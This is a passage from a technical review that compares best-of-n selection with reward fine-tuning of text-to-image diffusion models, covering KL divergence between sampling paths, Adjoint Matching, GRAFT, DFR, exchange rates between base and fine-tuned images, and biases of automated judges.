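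Gradient training did worse than selection here. The same team fine-tuned SANA-Sprint directly on the same rewards, and its one-picture score fell from 0.70 to 0.67. With four sampling steps it fell from 0.73 to 0.62. The team used this fine-tuning as a baseline for their own method, so someone else might have tuned it better. But Wang, Niu and colleagues found that every gradient method they used on FLUX.1-dev raised its GenEval score, from 63% to between 66% and 70%.

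A rough comparison across papers is more favorable to training. Fine-tuning FLUX with Wang, Niu and colleagues' best variant for this measure raised its average ImageReward score from 1.01 to 1.52, with only one picture per prompt. Ma and colleagues raised the score of the same base model from 0.97 to 1.58 with random search over 96 pictures. The prompts differ, so the small gap between 1.52 and 1.58 means little. The search also had the advantage of selecting on ImageReward itself, whereas the training used a different reward. On a learned reward, a short training run may therefore replace dozens of candidates.

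### Rewards without a useful gradient

All of this requires a reward with a useful gradient, and many rewards that matter most for following prompts do not have one. GenEval counts the boxes an object detector outputs. Changing a pixel slightly almost never changes that count, so the gradient is zero, just as it is for a sampled token. The same is true of the text-recognition reward, which counts wrong letters, and of a yes-or-no answer from a vision-language model.

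Such checkers usually compute a smooth number, such as the detector's confidence or the probability of "yes", and a developer could backpropagate through it. But the gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the image, and adding a missing pizza is a large change. A slight increase in the detector's confidence may just mean that a patch of texture looks more like pizza.

Best-of-n and policy-gradient RL need only the score, so they can use any of these checks. The largest gain on GenEval in the experiments so far, from 63% to 95% with Flow-GRPO, came from RL on the rule-based reward. The FLUX models trained with reward gradients also started at 63% but reached at most 70%, and they never trained on GenEval's rules. These results show how much a developer could lose by choosing a reward because it has a gradient, but they don't show that RL is the better algorithm, since the generators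 and rewards both differ.

Memory is another limit. ReNO needs 15 GB for SD-Turbo and 50 GB for the 12-billion-parameter FLUX-schnell, even though each generates a picture in one step. Best-of-n needs only enough memory to generate one picture and score it.

### Pictures that fool the reward

Gradient-based optimisation favours whatever raises the score, including patterns that no person would like. Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, report that simple noise optimisation sometimes produces high-reward pictures that the base model would never generate. They penalise noise that is statistically unlikely to be random.

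Kim, Kim and Park try to avoid the problem by sampling from the tilted distribution instead of maximizing the reward. Their method, DAS, works like Feynman-Kac steering but also nudges each latent with the approximate gradient. The weights that determine which latents to duplicate or drop also correct for errors in the nudges. The reward has little influence at first and more as predictions of the finished picture become reliable. The method provably converges to the tilted distribution as the number of latents grows. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS matched or beat fine-tuned models on the target reward while keeping more variety and higher scores on other rewards.

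They also explain why a KL penalty in training may not preserve variety. Training minimises KL(model ‖ tilted distribution), which heavily penalises the model for producing pictures that are rare under the tilted distribution, but penalises it much less for leaving out one of several good kinds of picture. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) gives the same explanation for over-optimisation and adds a second, that the gradient of a reward model is brittle.

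In *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) later compared DAS with direct noise optimisation on the same base model, with PickScore as the target. The other two columns show scores that neither method optimised.

| Method | PickScore (target) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.218 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
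| Direct noise optimisation | 0.289 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

Direct noise optimisation raised PickScore, the target reward, much more than DAS did, but it barely improved ImageReward and lowered the aesthetic score. Much of its PickScore gain probably didn't make the images any better for a viewer.

The last row is Null-TTA, the paper's own method, which uses the reward gradient to adjust the numbers that represent the empty prompt in the second network pass of guidance. Those numbers come from a text encoder, so changing them tends to change the content of the picture and not just its fine texture. At each step, the method also tries several candidates for the next latent and keeps the best, so it combines gradients with selection. Its results suggest that a method can raise the target score without lowering the others, though all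 three scores in the table come from networks, not human raters.

Selection can overfit a weak reward too. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated 16, 64 and 256 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, for each of several reward models, kept the picture it scored highest. With BLIP-2, a general vision-language model not trained on human preferences, the chosen pictures got worse as n grew. ImageReward sometimes favoured pictures in which an object was only partly visible. Their evidence for this decline is a set of example pictures, which shows that it happens but not how often.

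The TextNorm paper tested reward models on 27,500 pictures, each labelled by three people as matching its prompt or not. For prompts with two objects, the average precision of the five highest-scored pictures was 0.58 for BLIP-2 and 0.85 for PickScore, where 1 would mean that all five matched. To make the rewards more reliable, TextNorm compares a picture's score for the real prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" in place of "two dogs". If the wrong prompts score almost as well, it lowers the reward. Using TextNorm with a combination of two reward models raised the average precision to 0.94.

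TextNorm, the better reward, also helped when used for RL fine-tuning. People judged that the resulting pictures matched their prompts much better than those from models trained on ImageReward or PickScore, but looked worse. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suspect that RL, as the stronger optimiser, improved the match with the prompt at the expense of appearance.

In the linear example, selection and gradient steps move the average latent in the same direction, so at equal reward they would exploit the reward's errors equally. But best-of-256 is at most 4.55 nats from the base model and can only return a picture that the base model generated. Gradient steps have neither limit unless the developer adds one.

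## Whether distance from the base model can be compared

Language-model studies found that best-of-n reaches a given reward at a lower KL divergence from the base model than RL does. Repeating the test on an image generator requires measuring the reward and the divergence for both methods. The rewards are easy to measure, and the divergence for best-of-n can be calculated from the number of draws. But for a fine-tuned image generator, developers usually compute a different quantity, which can be far larger than the divergence between the finished pictures.

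### The probability of an answer and of a picture

With a language model, researchers sample an answer from the fine-tuned model and compare the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models give to each token. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the fine-tuned model and 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9 under the base model, its log ratio is ln 2 + ln 2 + 0, or 1.39. The average log ratio over many sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

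A diffusion model with a stochastic sampler can reach the same picture through infinitely many sequences of latents. If $x_T$ is the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished latent, the density of $x_0$ is an integral over everything in between:

$$p(x_0) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{i=1}^{T} p(x_{i-1}\mid x_i)\; dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Each factor is a bell curve, but a network computes its centre, so the integral has no formula. Fan and colleagues argue that, unlike in language models, a penalty for images should apply only to the final picture, but they had to use their upper bound instead.

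With a deterministic sampler, only one path leads to each picture, so the picture's density is the density of its starting noise divided by the factor by which the sampler stretches the space around that noise. This takes a lot of compute to calculate. The latent of a 512 by 512 picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium holds about 65,000 numbers, so the exact stretching factor is the determinant of a matrix with about 65,000 rows and columns. Estimates that avoid the full matrix need many extra passes through the network for each picture.

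### Adding up the steps

The usual substitute compares whole paths, where a path is the sequence of latents from the starting noise to the finished latent. The probability of a path is a product over its steps, as the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the path's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its steps. The starting noise adds nothing to this sum because both models draw it from the same distribution.

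At each step, both models draw the next latent $y$ from a bell curve of the same width $\sigma_i$, but around different centres, $\mu_i$ for the fine-tuned model and $\mu_i^{\text{base}}$ for the base model. The log ratio of the step is

$$\frac{\|y-\mu_i^{\text{base}}\|^2 - \|y-\mu_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Since the fine-tuned model draws $y$ around $\mu_i$, the first squared distance is larger than the second by $\|\mu_i-\mu_i^{\text{base}}\|^2$ on average. The KL divergence between the paths is therefore

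$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\|\mu_i-\mu_i^{\text{base}}\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

where the average is over the fine-tuned model's paths. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, derive both parts of this result, and *Reward Score Matching* (2026) arrives at the same expression for each step.

This is an upper bound because the same total also equals the KL divergence between the finished latents plus a second part that is never negative. The second part is the average divergence between the paths that lead to the same finished latent. If two models make the same pictures by different paths, it can be large while the first part is zero. Text has no second part, because a finished answer contains every token the model drew.

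The formula breaks down as the sampler becomes deterministic, because $\sigma_i$ is in the denominator. A one-dimensional example shows how badly. Suppose that in one direction the base model's finished latents follow a standard normal distribution, and that fine-tuning has shifted them by one standard deviation. The KL divergence between the finished latents is 0.5 nats. Now let a flow model generate both distributions with a stochastic sampler whose noise is $c$ times a certain reference level (the reason for choosing that level comes later). In the limit of many small steps, the integral works out to

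$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(c+\frac{1}{c}\right)^2 \times 0.5$$

| Sampler noise, as a multiple of the reference level | KL between finished latents (nats) | KL between paths (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 0 (deterministic) | 0.5 | infinite |

The distribution of pictures is the same in every row, yet a researcher could multiply this model's measured distance by a thousand just by turning down the sampler's noise.

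The formula for best-of-n gives the KL divergence for finished outputs. A plot that put both methods on one axis and used the path divergence for RL would show the RL curve too far to the right by an unknown amount. If an RL run still came close to best-of-n on such a plot, that would be strong evidence that RL uses its KL divergence efficiently. A large gap would be only weak evidence that RL is inefficient, because the overstated divergence could account for it.

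Applying the path formula to both methods would not make their distances comparable either. Under a deterministic sampler, best-of-n picks a starting noise and then follows the base model exactly, so its sum over steps is zero for every n, while the sum for any fine-tuned model that changes the pictures is infinite.

### What a path penalty does to the starting noise

Training with a path penalty also has a different optimum from training with a penalty on finished pictures. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) trace this difference to the starting noise and call it the initial value function bias.

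Write $z$ for the starting noise and $x$ for the finished latent. With a path penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best possible model produces

$$p^*(z,x) = p(z,x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z(z)}, \qquad Z(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x)/\lambda}\,\big|\,z\big]$$

The tilted distribution has the same numerator but divides by one constant $Z$ for all pictures. Here each starting noise has its own constant, which cancels any advantage it had over the others, so every starting noise keeps its original probability. The training can improve what the model does with a given noise, but unlike best-of-n, it cannot shift probability toward noises that tend to lead to good pictures.

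In the earlier example, the base model succeeds 10% of the time and $\lambda = 0.28$ multiplies the odds of success by 36. How much of this gain remains under a path penalty depends on how much the starting noise determines the outcome.

| Role of the starting noise | Tilted distribution | Optimum with a path penalty | Best-of-16, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every noise succeeds 10% of the time | 80% | 80% | 81% |
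| Half the noises succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 80% | 45% | 81% |
| A tenth of the noises always succeed, the rest never | 80% | 10% | 81% |

In the middle row, the odds for the good half start at 1 in 4 and rise to 9 to 1, a 90% success rate, while the other half stays at zero.

The last row is the deterministic case, where the optimum is the base model itself. If each $z$ leads to a single picture $x$, the average that defines $Z(z)$ includes only one value, so $Z(z) = e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. This cancels the numerator and leaves $p^*(z,x) = p(z,x)$. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' notation, the exponent is the reward plus the value function of the starting noise, which in this case equals minus the reward, so the exponent is zero. They also point out that fine-tuning a noiseless sampler in this way would have no effect. The infinite path divergence leads to the same conclusion,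 since no finite reward could offset it.

Actual training runs are not at this extreme. Flow-GRPO trains with a stochastic sampler and a small penalty, and many starting noises lead to different pictures after training. Bhatnagar gave both models the same 32 starting noises for each prompt, and the fine-tuned model made a correct picture from 51.7% of the noises on which the base model had failed.

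The bias complicates one of Bhatnagar's tests. An ideal penalty on finished pictures would raise the log-odds of success equally for every prompt. They rose by 1.80 on average, but unequally, and sampling noise could not account for 69% of the variation between prompts. However, Flow-GRPO penalises paths rather than finished pictures, and the table shows that gains can then differ greatly even with the same penalty weight and base rate. The uneven rise therefore does not by itself prove that training did more than reweight the base model's outputs. But the gains were larger where the base model was weaker, and the bias would explain that only if the starting noise mattered least on the hardest prompts.

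Dropping the penalty avoids the bias but is not an obvious improvement. On Bhatnagar's new prompts, the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained without the penalty made a correct picture 58.1% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the main checkpoint. The two runs may also differ in other ways, such as training length.

### A sampler that forgets its starting noise

The bias disappears if the starting noise has no influence on the finished picture, because $Z(z)$ is then the same for every $z$. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For a flow model that mixes picture and noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$, the memoryless schedule adds fresh noise with a variance, per unit of time, of

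$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

This is infinite at the start, where $t=1$, and falls to zero at the end. A real sampler has to cap the first value. The first steps add so much fresh noise that none of the starting noise remains, and the last steps add almost none to the nearly finished picture. The original diffusion sampler, which Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation, already behaves this way in the limit of small steps, but the deterministic samplers now in common use do not.

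Only training requires this schedule. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a network trained to the optimum with it draws from the tilted distribution under any sampler in the family they study, including a deterministic one. They also prove that no other schedule in that family gives this guarantee.

The memoryless schedule is the reference level in the table of path divergences, where it made the path divergence equal to the divergence between finished latents. Under this schedule, the two are equal for any model trained to the optimum. With a constant $Z$, the log ratio of a whole path is $r(x)/\lambda - \ln Z$, which depends only on the finished latent, so averaging it over paths gives the same number as averaging it over finished latents. A developer who had trained a model to the optimum with this schedule could add up the step divergences and put the total on the same axis as best-of-n.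 For a model that stopped short of the optimum, the total would still be only an upper bound on the divergence between finished latents.

Their training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, generates pictures with the memoryless schedule, carries the gradient of each picture's reward back along the path through the base model, and trains the network to change its prediction at each step in proportion to the gradient there. In their experiments it outperformed existing fine-tuning methods on realism, fit to the prompt and preference rewards not used in training, and it kept the pictures varied.

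Earlier attempts to remove the bias involved learning a new distribution for the starting noise, which requires an additional model. The noise hypernetwork of Eyring and colleagues also addresses the starting noise.

### Penalties on the pictures themselves

Another solution is to train on selected pictures. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) describe GRAFT, which generates pictures with the base model, keeps those with the highest rewards and fine-tunes on them with the ordinary diffusion loss. This is similar to what Gui and colleagues did for text, and it works without the missing density because selecting pictures requires only their rewards.

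They prove that for a wide family of selection rules, as for best-of-n, the selected pictures follow the distribution that exactly optimises a KL-penalised objective with a transformed reward. The KL term compares distributions of finished pictures. Keeping the top 1 of 4 is best-of-4, which has a divergence of 0.64 nats. Keeping the top 10 of 100 can make no picture more than ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. These figures are for the training set. A model that learned its distribution perfectly would have the same divergence from the base model, but a real model makes errors, so its divergence may differ.

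Anil and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2. The reward was VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. The table gives the average score, out of 100, after fine-tuning on GenAI-Bench prompts with the top 10 of 100.

| Model | GenAI-Bench | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.9 | 73.5 |
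| DDPO | 65.7 | 72.1 |
| GRAFT | 70.5 | 79.9 |
| P-GRAFT | 71.9 | 81.0 |

P-GRAFT trains the model only for the first three quarters of the denoising steps and leaves the last quarter to the base model. For this generator and reward, training on selected pictures improved on the base model, but DDPO, the policy-gradient RL method of Black's group, did not, even with more samples and computation than GRAFT. Adding a KL penalty to DDPO did not noticeably help. The scores come from the reward that the methods trained on, and the GRAFT team ran the DDPO baseline itself.

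Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep RL and add a second penalty. The usual one, they object, punishes any change in how the network moves a latent, even if the finished pictures stay the same. Their method, DFR, adds a bonus to each picture's reward that depends on other pictures for the same prompt. In the simplest version the bonus is

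$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|^b - \mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^b$$

where $x'$ is another picture from the model in training, $y$ is a picture from the base model and $b$ is between 0 and 2. The first term rewards a picture for differing from the model's other pictures, and the second penalises it for being far from the base model's. Both use distances between latents, so the method needs neither a density nor an extra network. The old penalty stays in place, because it keeps training stable.

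They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's rules and compared the models at equal reward. For each prompt, they took 64 pictures from the fine-tuned model and 64 from the base model. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between the two sets, which compares the averages and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts. They measured diversity as the average perceptual difference between two pictures for the same prompt.

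| Model, at a GenEval score of 96% | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (63%) | – | 0.302 |
| RL with the usual penalty | 120 | 0.174 |
| DFR, latent distances | 111 | 0.196 |
| DFR, diversity bonus | 114 | 0.225 |

Strengthening the usual penalty did not achieve this. With RAM, the RL method that Passaro and colleagues built on, only one of the four penalty weights they tried reached 96% in all three runs. The largest weight did not reach 95%. The third row shows the more convincing improvement, because the model in the last row was trained on a measure closely related to the diversity measure. All the fine-tuned models lost much of the base model's variety.

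Drift and diversity could also be measured for best-of-n. A researcher could collect 64 selected pictures for each prompt and run the same comparison at equal reward. But neither measure is in nats, so the results would not show how close either method comes to the theoretical limit.

### The missing plot

A search of preprints found no plot of reward against KL divergence that includes both best-of-n and RL for one image generator. The two most direct comparisons, Bhatnagar's study and Wang and Ying's *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), put the number of pictures on the horizontal axis instead of KL divergence. Wang and Ying draw up to 128 pictures per prompt from the base model and several fine-tuned ones. For fine-tuning alone, *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) comes close to the missing plot. It varies the weight of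 the KL penalty to trace a trade-off curve for each of three methods.

Most of the missing plot would be easy to draw. The researcher would choose a learned reward such as PickScore, so that ties are rare, and score a few thousand base-model pictures for each prompt. Those scores give the whole best-of-n curve and, as in the language-model experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the theoretical limit. Only the horizontal position of each RL checkpoint would still be missing.

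A yes-or-no test on finished pictures is enough to put a lower bound on a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its base model, because no such test can make two distributions look further apart than they are. In one of Bhatnagar's checks, which used prompts that ask for a position, people accepted 26.6% of single pictures from the base model and 92.4% from the fine-tuned one. The KL divergence between those two rates is 0.98 nats, so the fine-tuned model's average distance from the base model on these prompts is at least that large. Best-of-n reaches the same distance at n = 7. The true value could be much larger, since a model can change in ways that a yes-or-no test doesn't detect.

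The researcher could get an upper bound by running both models with the memoryless sampler and adding up the distance between them at each step. If the upper and lower bounds were close, the checkpoint's position on the axis would be precise enough to use.

If they were far apart, the remaining option would be to calculate densities with a deterministic sampler. For each picture from the fine-tuned model, the researcher would run the base model's sampler backwards to find the starting noise that would have produced it. Anil and colleagues give a method that inverts a flow sampler exactly if its steps are small enough, although they use it for a different purpose. The researcher would then work out both stretching factors and average the log ratio over many pictures. The main difficulty would be precision, because the log density of a typical starting noise with 65,000 numbers is about −93,000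 nats, and a systematic error of one part in ten thousand would be about three times the whole distance of best-of-64.

With the checkpoints, the plot could distinguish between two explanations of the language-model result. If RL again fell well below the limit while best-of-n stayed near it, the inefficiency would probably come from the RL algorithms, whatever the generator produces. If the RL checkpoints lay close to the limit, the gap found for text would not carry over to images. A separate judge should also score the same pictures.

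## How many base-model images one fine-tuned image is worth

The two methods can also be compared without KL divergence, by counting pictures. Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model is correct as often as one picture from the fine-tuned model. If $A(n)$ is the accuracy of best-of-n and $a$ the accuracy of one fine-tuned image, the rate is

$$n^* = \min\{\,n\ge 1 : A(n)\ge a\,\}$$

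with interpolation between whole numbers. Each selector has its own rate. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, the rate is 7.5 with a perfect selector. With an off-the-shelf vision-language selector, even 32 base images are not enough. Both figures average over two very different kinds of prompt, and both depend on who judges the images.

### How the comparison works

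Bhatnagar wrote 398 new test prompts. Of these, 258 use objects that GenEval's detector can recognise but combine them in harder ways than the training prompts did, for example "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects that the detector can't recognise, as in "a photo of a crown right of a sunflower". All 398 use GenEval's sentence templates, which the fine-tuned model was trained on. This may favour RL, and Bhatnagar cites other work in which a model trained this way lost accuracy when researchers reworded its prompts.

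Both models generated 32 images per prompt from the same 32 starting noises. For the 156 prompts that either model got right at most 4 times, both generated 96 more images per prompt.

The selector, InternVL3.5-8B, is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Two other models judge the images. The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The detector judge applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector that was not used in training. An image counts as correct only if both judges pass it.

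Before generating any test image, Bhatnagar fixed the selector, the judging rule and a single main test, which compares best-of-16 with one fine-tuned image over all prompts. The plan also set the base model's guidance to whatever value made best-of-16 most accurate on a separate set of prompts, so the base model did not start at a disadvantage. (The plan is a time-stamped file in a private repository, which is weaker than a public registration.)

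Three people who were not authors of the study labelled images without knowing which model had made them. Two of them supplied nearly all the labels in the checks described below, and most images have only one label. Those two agreed on 98 of 100 images that they both labelled.

### The rate with a perfect selector

According to the automatic judges, a single base-model image is correct for 41.2% of the prompts and a single fine-tuned image for 68.0%. With a perfect selector choosing among the base model's images, it takes 7.5 of them (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match one fine-tuned image, and 15.6 to match the better of two fine-tuned images.

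If every prompt had the same 41.2% chance of success, three base images would be more than enough to match one fine-tuned image. The real number is higher because the base model nearly always gets some prompts right and nearly always gets others wrong, and extra images do little for either group.

The rate therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. It is 6.3 on prompts with known objects and 22.4 on prompts with new objects, where one fine-tuned image is correct 92.8% of the time and the base model's curve flattens out just below that level. Zhang and Liu tested the same checkpoint on GenEval's own 553 prompts, with the training reward as the judge, and found a rate of 31. Yet 4 to 10 base images were enough for five of GenEval's six skills, and even 128 were not enough for positions, so no single skill has a rate near 31.

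Bhatnagar's prompts split the same way. The table shows six of the eleven prompt types, and its last column gives the difference people saw between best-of-16 with the vision-language selector and one fine-tuned image.

| Prompt type | One base image | One fine-tuned image | Exchange rate, perfect selector | Best-of-16 minus fine-tuned, people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 74% | 83% | 1.7 | 0 |
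| Two counted kinds of object | 10% | 16% | 1.7 | +18 |
| Three coloured objects | 15% | 46% | 5.5 | −7 |
| Counting, new objects | 48% | 92% | 15.3 | −4 |
| Colours and a position | 14% | 73% | over 32 | −37 |
| Position, new objects | 22% | 92% | over 32 | −37 |

Each type has between 19 and 60 prompts, so the smaller differences in the last column could be chance. The two position types stand out. So do the prompts that ask for counts of two kinds of object, where selection does better, possibly because Flow-GRPO's training prompts only ask for a count of one kind. Bhatnagar did not test this explanation.

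### With a selector that can be deployed

In the registered test, best-of-16 with the vision-language selector was correct for 58.8% of the prompts, 9.3 percentage points below one fine-tuned image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Using 32 images raised this only to 60.3%.

The judges found at least one correct image among the 16 for 75.6% of the prompts, so the selector often fails to pick a correct image when there is one. Older scorers did much worse, at 46.5% for PickScore and 47.2% for CLIPScore. Even the GenEval reward, which was used to train the RL model, did slightly worse than the vision-language selector on the prompts that GenEval can score (43.2% against 46.0%). Larger selectors helped little, since versions with 14 and 38 billion parameters left gaps of 6.2 and 8.4 points.

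Other ways of searching with the same compute did not help much either. Bhatnagar tried scoring 32 half-finished previews and completing the best four, and also drawing new starting noises close to the best one so far. Each method gained 1.8 points. Both rely on the same selector to pick out a correct picture, so they have the same limit.

People found a smaller gap than the automatic judges did. In the first check, they judged the selected image correct for 70.4% of the prompts and the fine-tuned image correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. Bhatnagar decided on this check only after seeing the registered result, so a second check followed with its own plan and a new random draw, and there the gap was 6.5 points. A third check concerned the perfect selector. In the first part, people judged the image that the automatic judges had chosen. In the second, they looked through up to eight base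 images themselves until they found a correct one.

| Who selects | n | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B selector, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8B selector, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B selector, second check | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The automatic judges | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| The automatic judges | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
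| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The numbers are percentage points, and a negative number means the fine-tuned image was correct more often. The rows are not independent, because they all use the same prompts and draw on the same stored images. Still, no matter who selects the best-of-n image, the fine-tuned model does much better on positions, and best-of-n does as well or better on everything else.

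The figure for all prompts depends mostly on how many of them ask for a position. In the first check, about 20% did. The figure was −36.7 for those prompts and 2.2 for the rest, and $0.2 \times (-36.7) + 0.8 \times 2.2$ gives about the reported −5.5. If half the prompts had asked for a position, the same results on each kind of prompt would have given about −17. The share in GenEval is 18%, so Bhatnagar's mix is not unusual for this kind of benchmark, but nobody has shown that it resembles what users ask for.

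Best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, while generating one image with the fine-tuned model takes 1.75 seconds. At that rate, Bhatnagar estimates, it takes about 134,000 prompts to save the GPU time used by every 1,000 GPU-hours of training.

### Why positions are different

When prompts don't specify a position, a person finds a correct image among three base-model images for 76.2% of prompts, and a single fine-tuned image is correct for 75.9%. When prompts do specify a position, a person finds a correct image among eight base-model images for 51.9% of prompts, and a single fine-tuned image is correct for 92.4%.

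For 38 of the 79 position prompts, none of the eight base-model images was correct, so no selector could have helped on those prompts at n = 8. On average, a single base image is correct 26.6% of the time. If every prompt had that same chance, eight images would include a correct one 92% of the time, and best-of-8 would match the fine-tuned model.

This part of the third check somewhat favours the base model. Labellers saw the base images for a prompt one after another and stopped at the first one they accepted, so the base model had up to eight chances to benefit from a labeller's mistake, while the fine-tuned model had one. Correcting for these mistakes would widen the gap on positions and could shrink the base model's lead on the other prompts. The labellers also finished most of this part a day after the plan's deadline.

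For a few prompts, there may be no practical exchange rate. Within 128 tries, the fine-tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and failed on only 3 that the base model solved. Bhatnagar then generated 1,024 base-model images for each of the 20, which was enough to solve 10 of them. Eight of the remaining ten combine a position with odd colours, like the green laptop and the pink pizza. The automatic judges may, however, have missed a correct image.

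### How the two judges err

On the 796 images of the first human check, the detector judge reported a gap of 10.8 points, about twice what people saw. The vision-language judge reported that best-of-16 was ahead by 0.5. Suppose that a share $c$ of a method's images is really correct, and that a judge passes a share $s$ of the correct images and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The judge then reports an accuracy of

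$$c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Because $s$ and $f$ differ between the two methods, the judge could widen or reverse the gap between them. If $s$ and $f$ were the same for both, the judge would only shrink the gap.

| Judge | Correct images passed: best-of-16 / fine-tuned | Wrong images passed: best-of-16 / fine-tuned | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% | −10.8 |
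| Vision-language | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% | +0.5 |

The detector judge wrongly rejects more of the base model's correct images than of the fine-tuned model's. Most of the difference comes from prompts with colours, where it is about 21 points, against about 5 elsewhere. The judge uses GenEval's colour check, which RL had trained the model to satisfy. When Bhatnagar substituted a colour classifier from another source, the difference on those prompts was still 21 points in the first check and 13 in the second. So the problem seems to come from checking colours object by object, not only from one particular classifier. RL may have trained the model to produce colours that such checks identify easily, but nobody has tested this. Object size is not the cause, because the fine-tuned model draws smaller objects, which both judges pass less often.

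The official GenEval code and the training reward are also biased toward fine-tuned images. On the prompts with known objects, they passed 56% to 70% of the correct best-of-16 images and 81% to 86% of the correct fine-tuned ones. This widened the gaps between the two to 10 to 17 points, compared with 6 or 7 when people judged. Zhang and Liu also used the training reward as their judge, so their exchange rates are probably somewhat too high.

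The vision-language judge recognises both models' correct images equally well but passes far more of the wrong best-of-16 images. The selector chose each of those images over 15 others, so when one is wrong, it tends to be wrong in a way that vision-language models miss. These extra false passes add almost five points to the measured accuracy of best-of-16, which nearly cancels the real gap. A stricter threshold didn't fix this. Neither did a judge four times as large or one from another model family, both of which also passed about a third of the wrong selected images.

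Automated judges can distort a comparison even when nobody has selected the images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, had people count objects and parts, such as chairs and dresser drawers, in images from two recent generators. People scored Qwen-Image-2512 25 points above FLUX.2-dev. All 20 tested combinations of vision-language model and instructions understated this difference, by 7.5 to 25 points. One combination gave an overall score within 3 points of the human one but showed almost no difference between the generators.

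When Li and colleagues added a third generator, Z-Image, people ranked it above FLUX.2-dev, 71% to 67%, but all four judge setups tested ranked it below. The judges favored FLUX.2-dev because they passed its images of traffic lights, which people mostly rejected as malformed or uncountable. This reversal depends on the choice of objects, and people's ranking also changes when the traffic lights are left out. A judge can therefore match people on average and still rank two generators wrongly because it makes more errors on one than on the other.

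### Calibrating a selector on single images

*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows why a score threshold that limits a selector's errors on ordinary images no longer guarantees that limit once the system searches. Suppose a service draws up to 16 images per prompt and delivers the first one that passes the selector. On an easy prompt, 90% of images pass and 5% of those are wrong. On a hard prompt, 10% pass and half of those are wrong. If the service drew only one image for each prompt, 9.5% of the passing images would be wrong. With up to 16 tries, the hard prompt produces a passing image 81% of the time, so it accounts for nearly half of the delivered images, and 25% of all delivered images are wrong.

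The same mechanism limits resampling of computer programs. Choosing the highest-scoring image instead of the first one that passes can add a further error.

Yin and colleagues tested this with FLUX.1-dev on a newer version of GenEval. They used a second vision-language model to measure loss from 0 to 1 and aimed for an average of at most 0.30. With a threshold fitted to single images, the average loss of delivered images rose from 0.234 to 0.310 as the limit on tries went from 4 to 16. With a threshold fitted to the output of the whole search, the average loss was 0.162. The second threshold is also stricter, and the service delivered an image for 44% of the prompts, compared with 57% under the first. People found at least one error in 28% of the images delivered under the second threshold and 38% under the first.

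The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from those numbers, because the interval around 0.310 includes the target. Part of the difference also comes from treating many images of the same prompt as independent. When the fitting used only one image per prompt, the loss was 0.196. But the principle still matters for any claim that a selector is, for example, 95% reliable, since that figure usually describes random images rather than the ones best-of-n picks.

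### Best-of-2,048 with SANA 1.5

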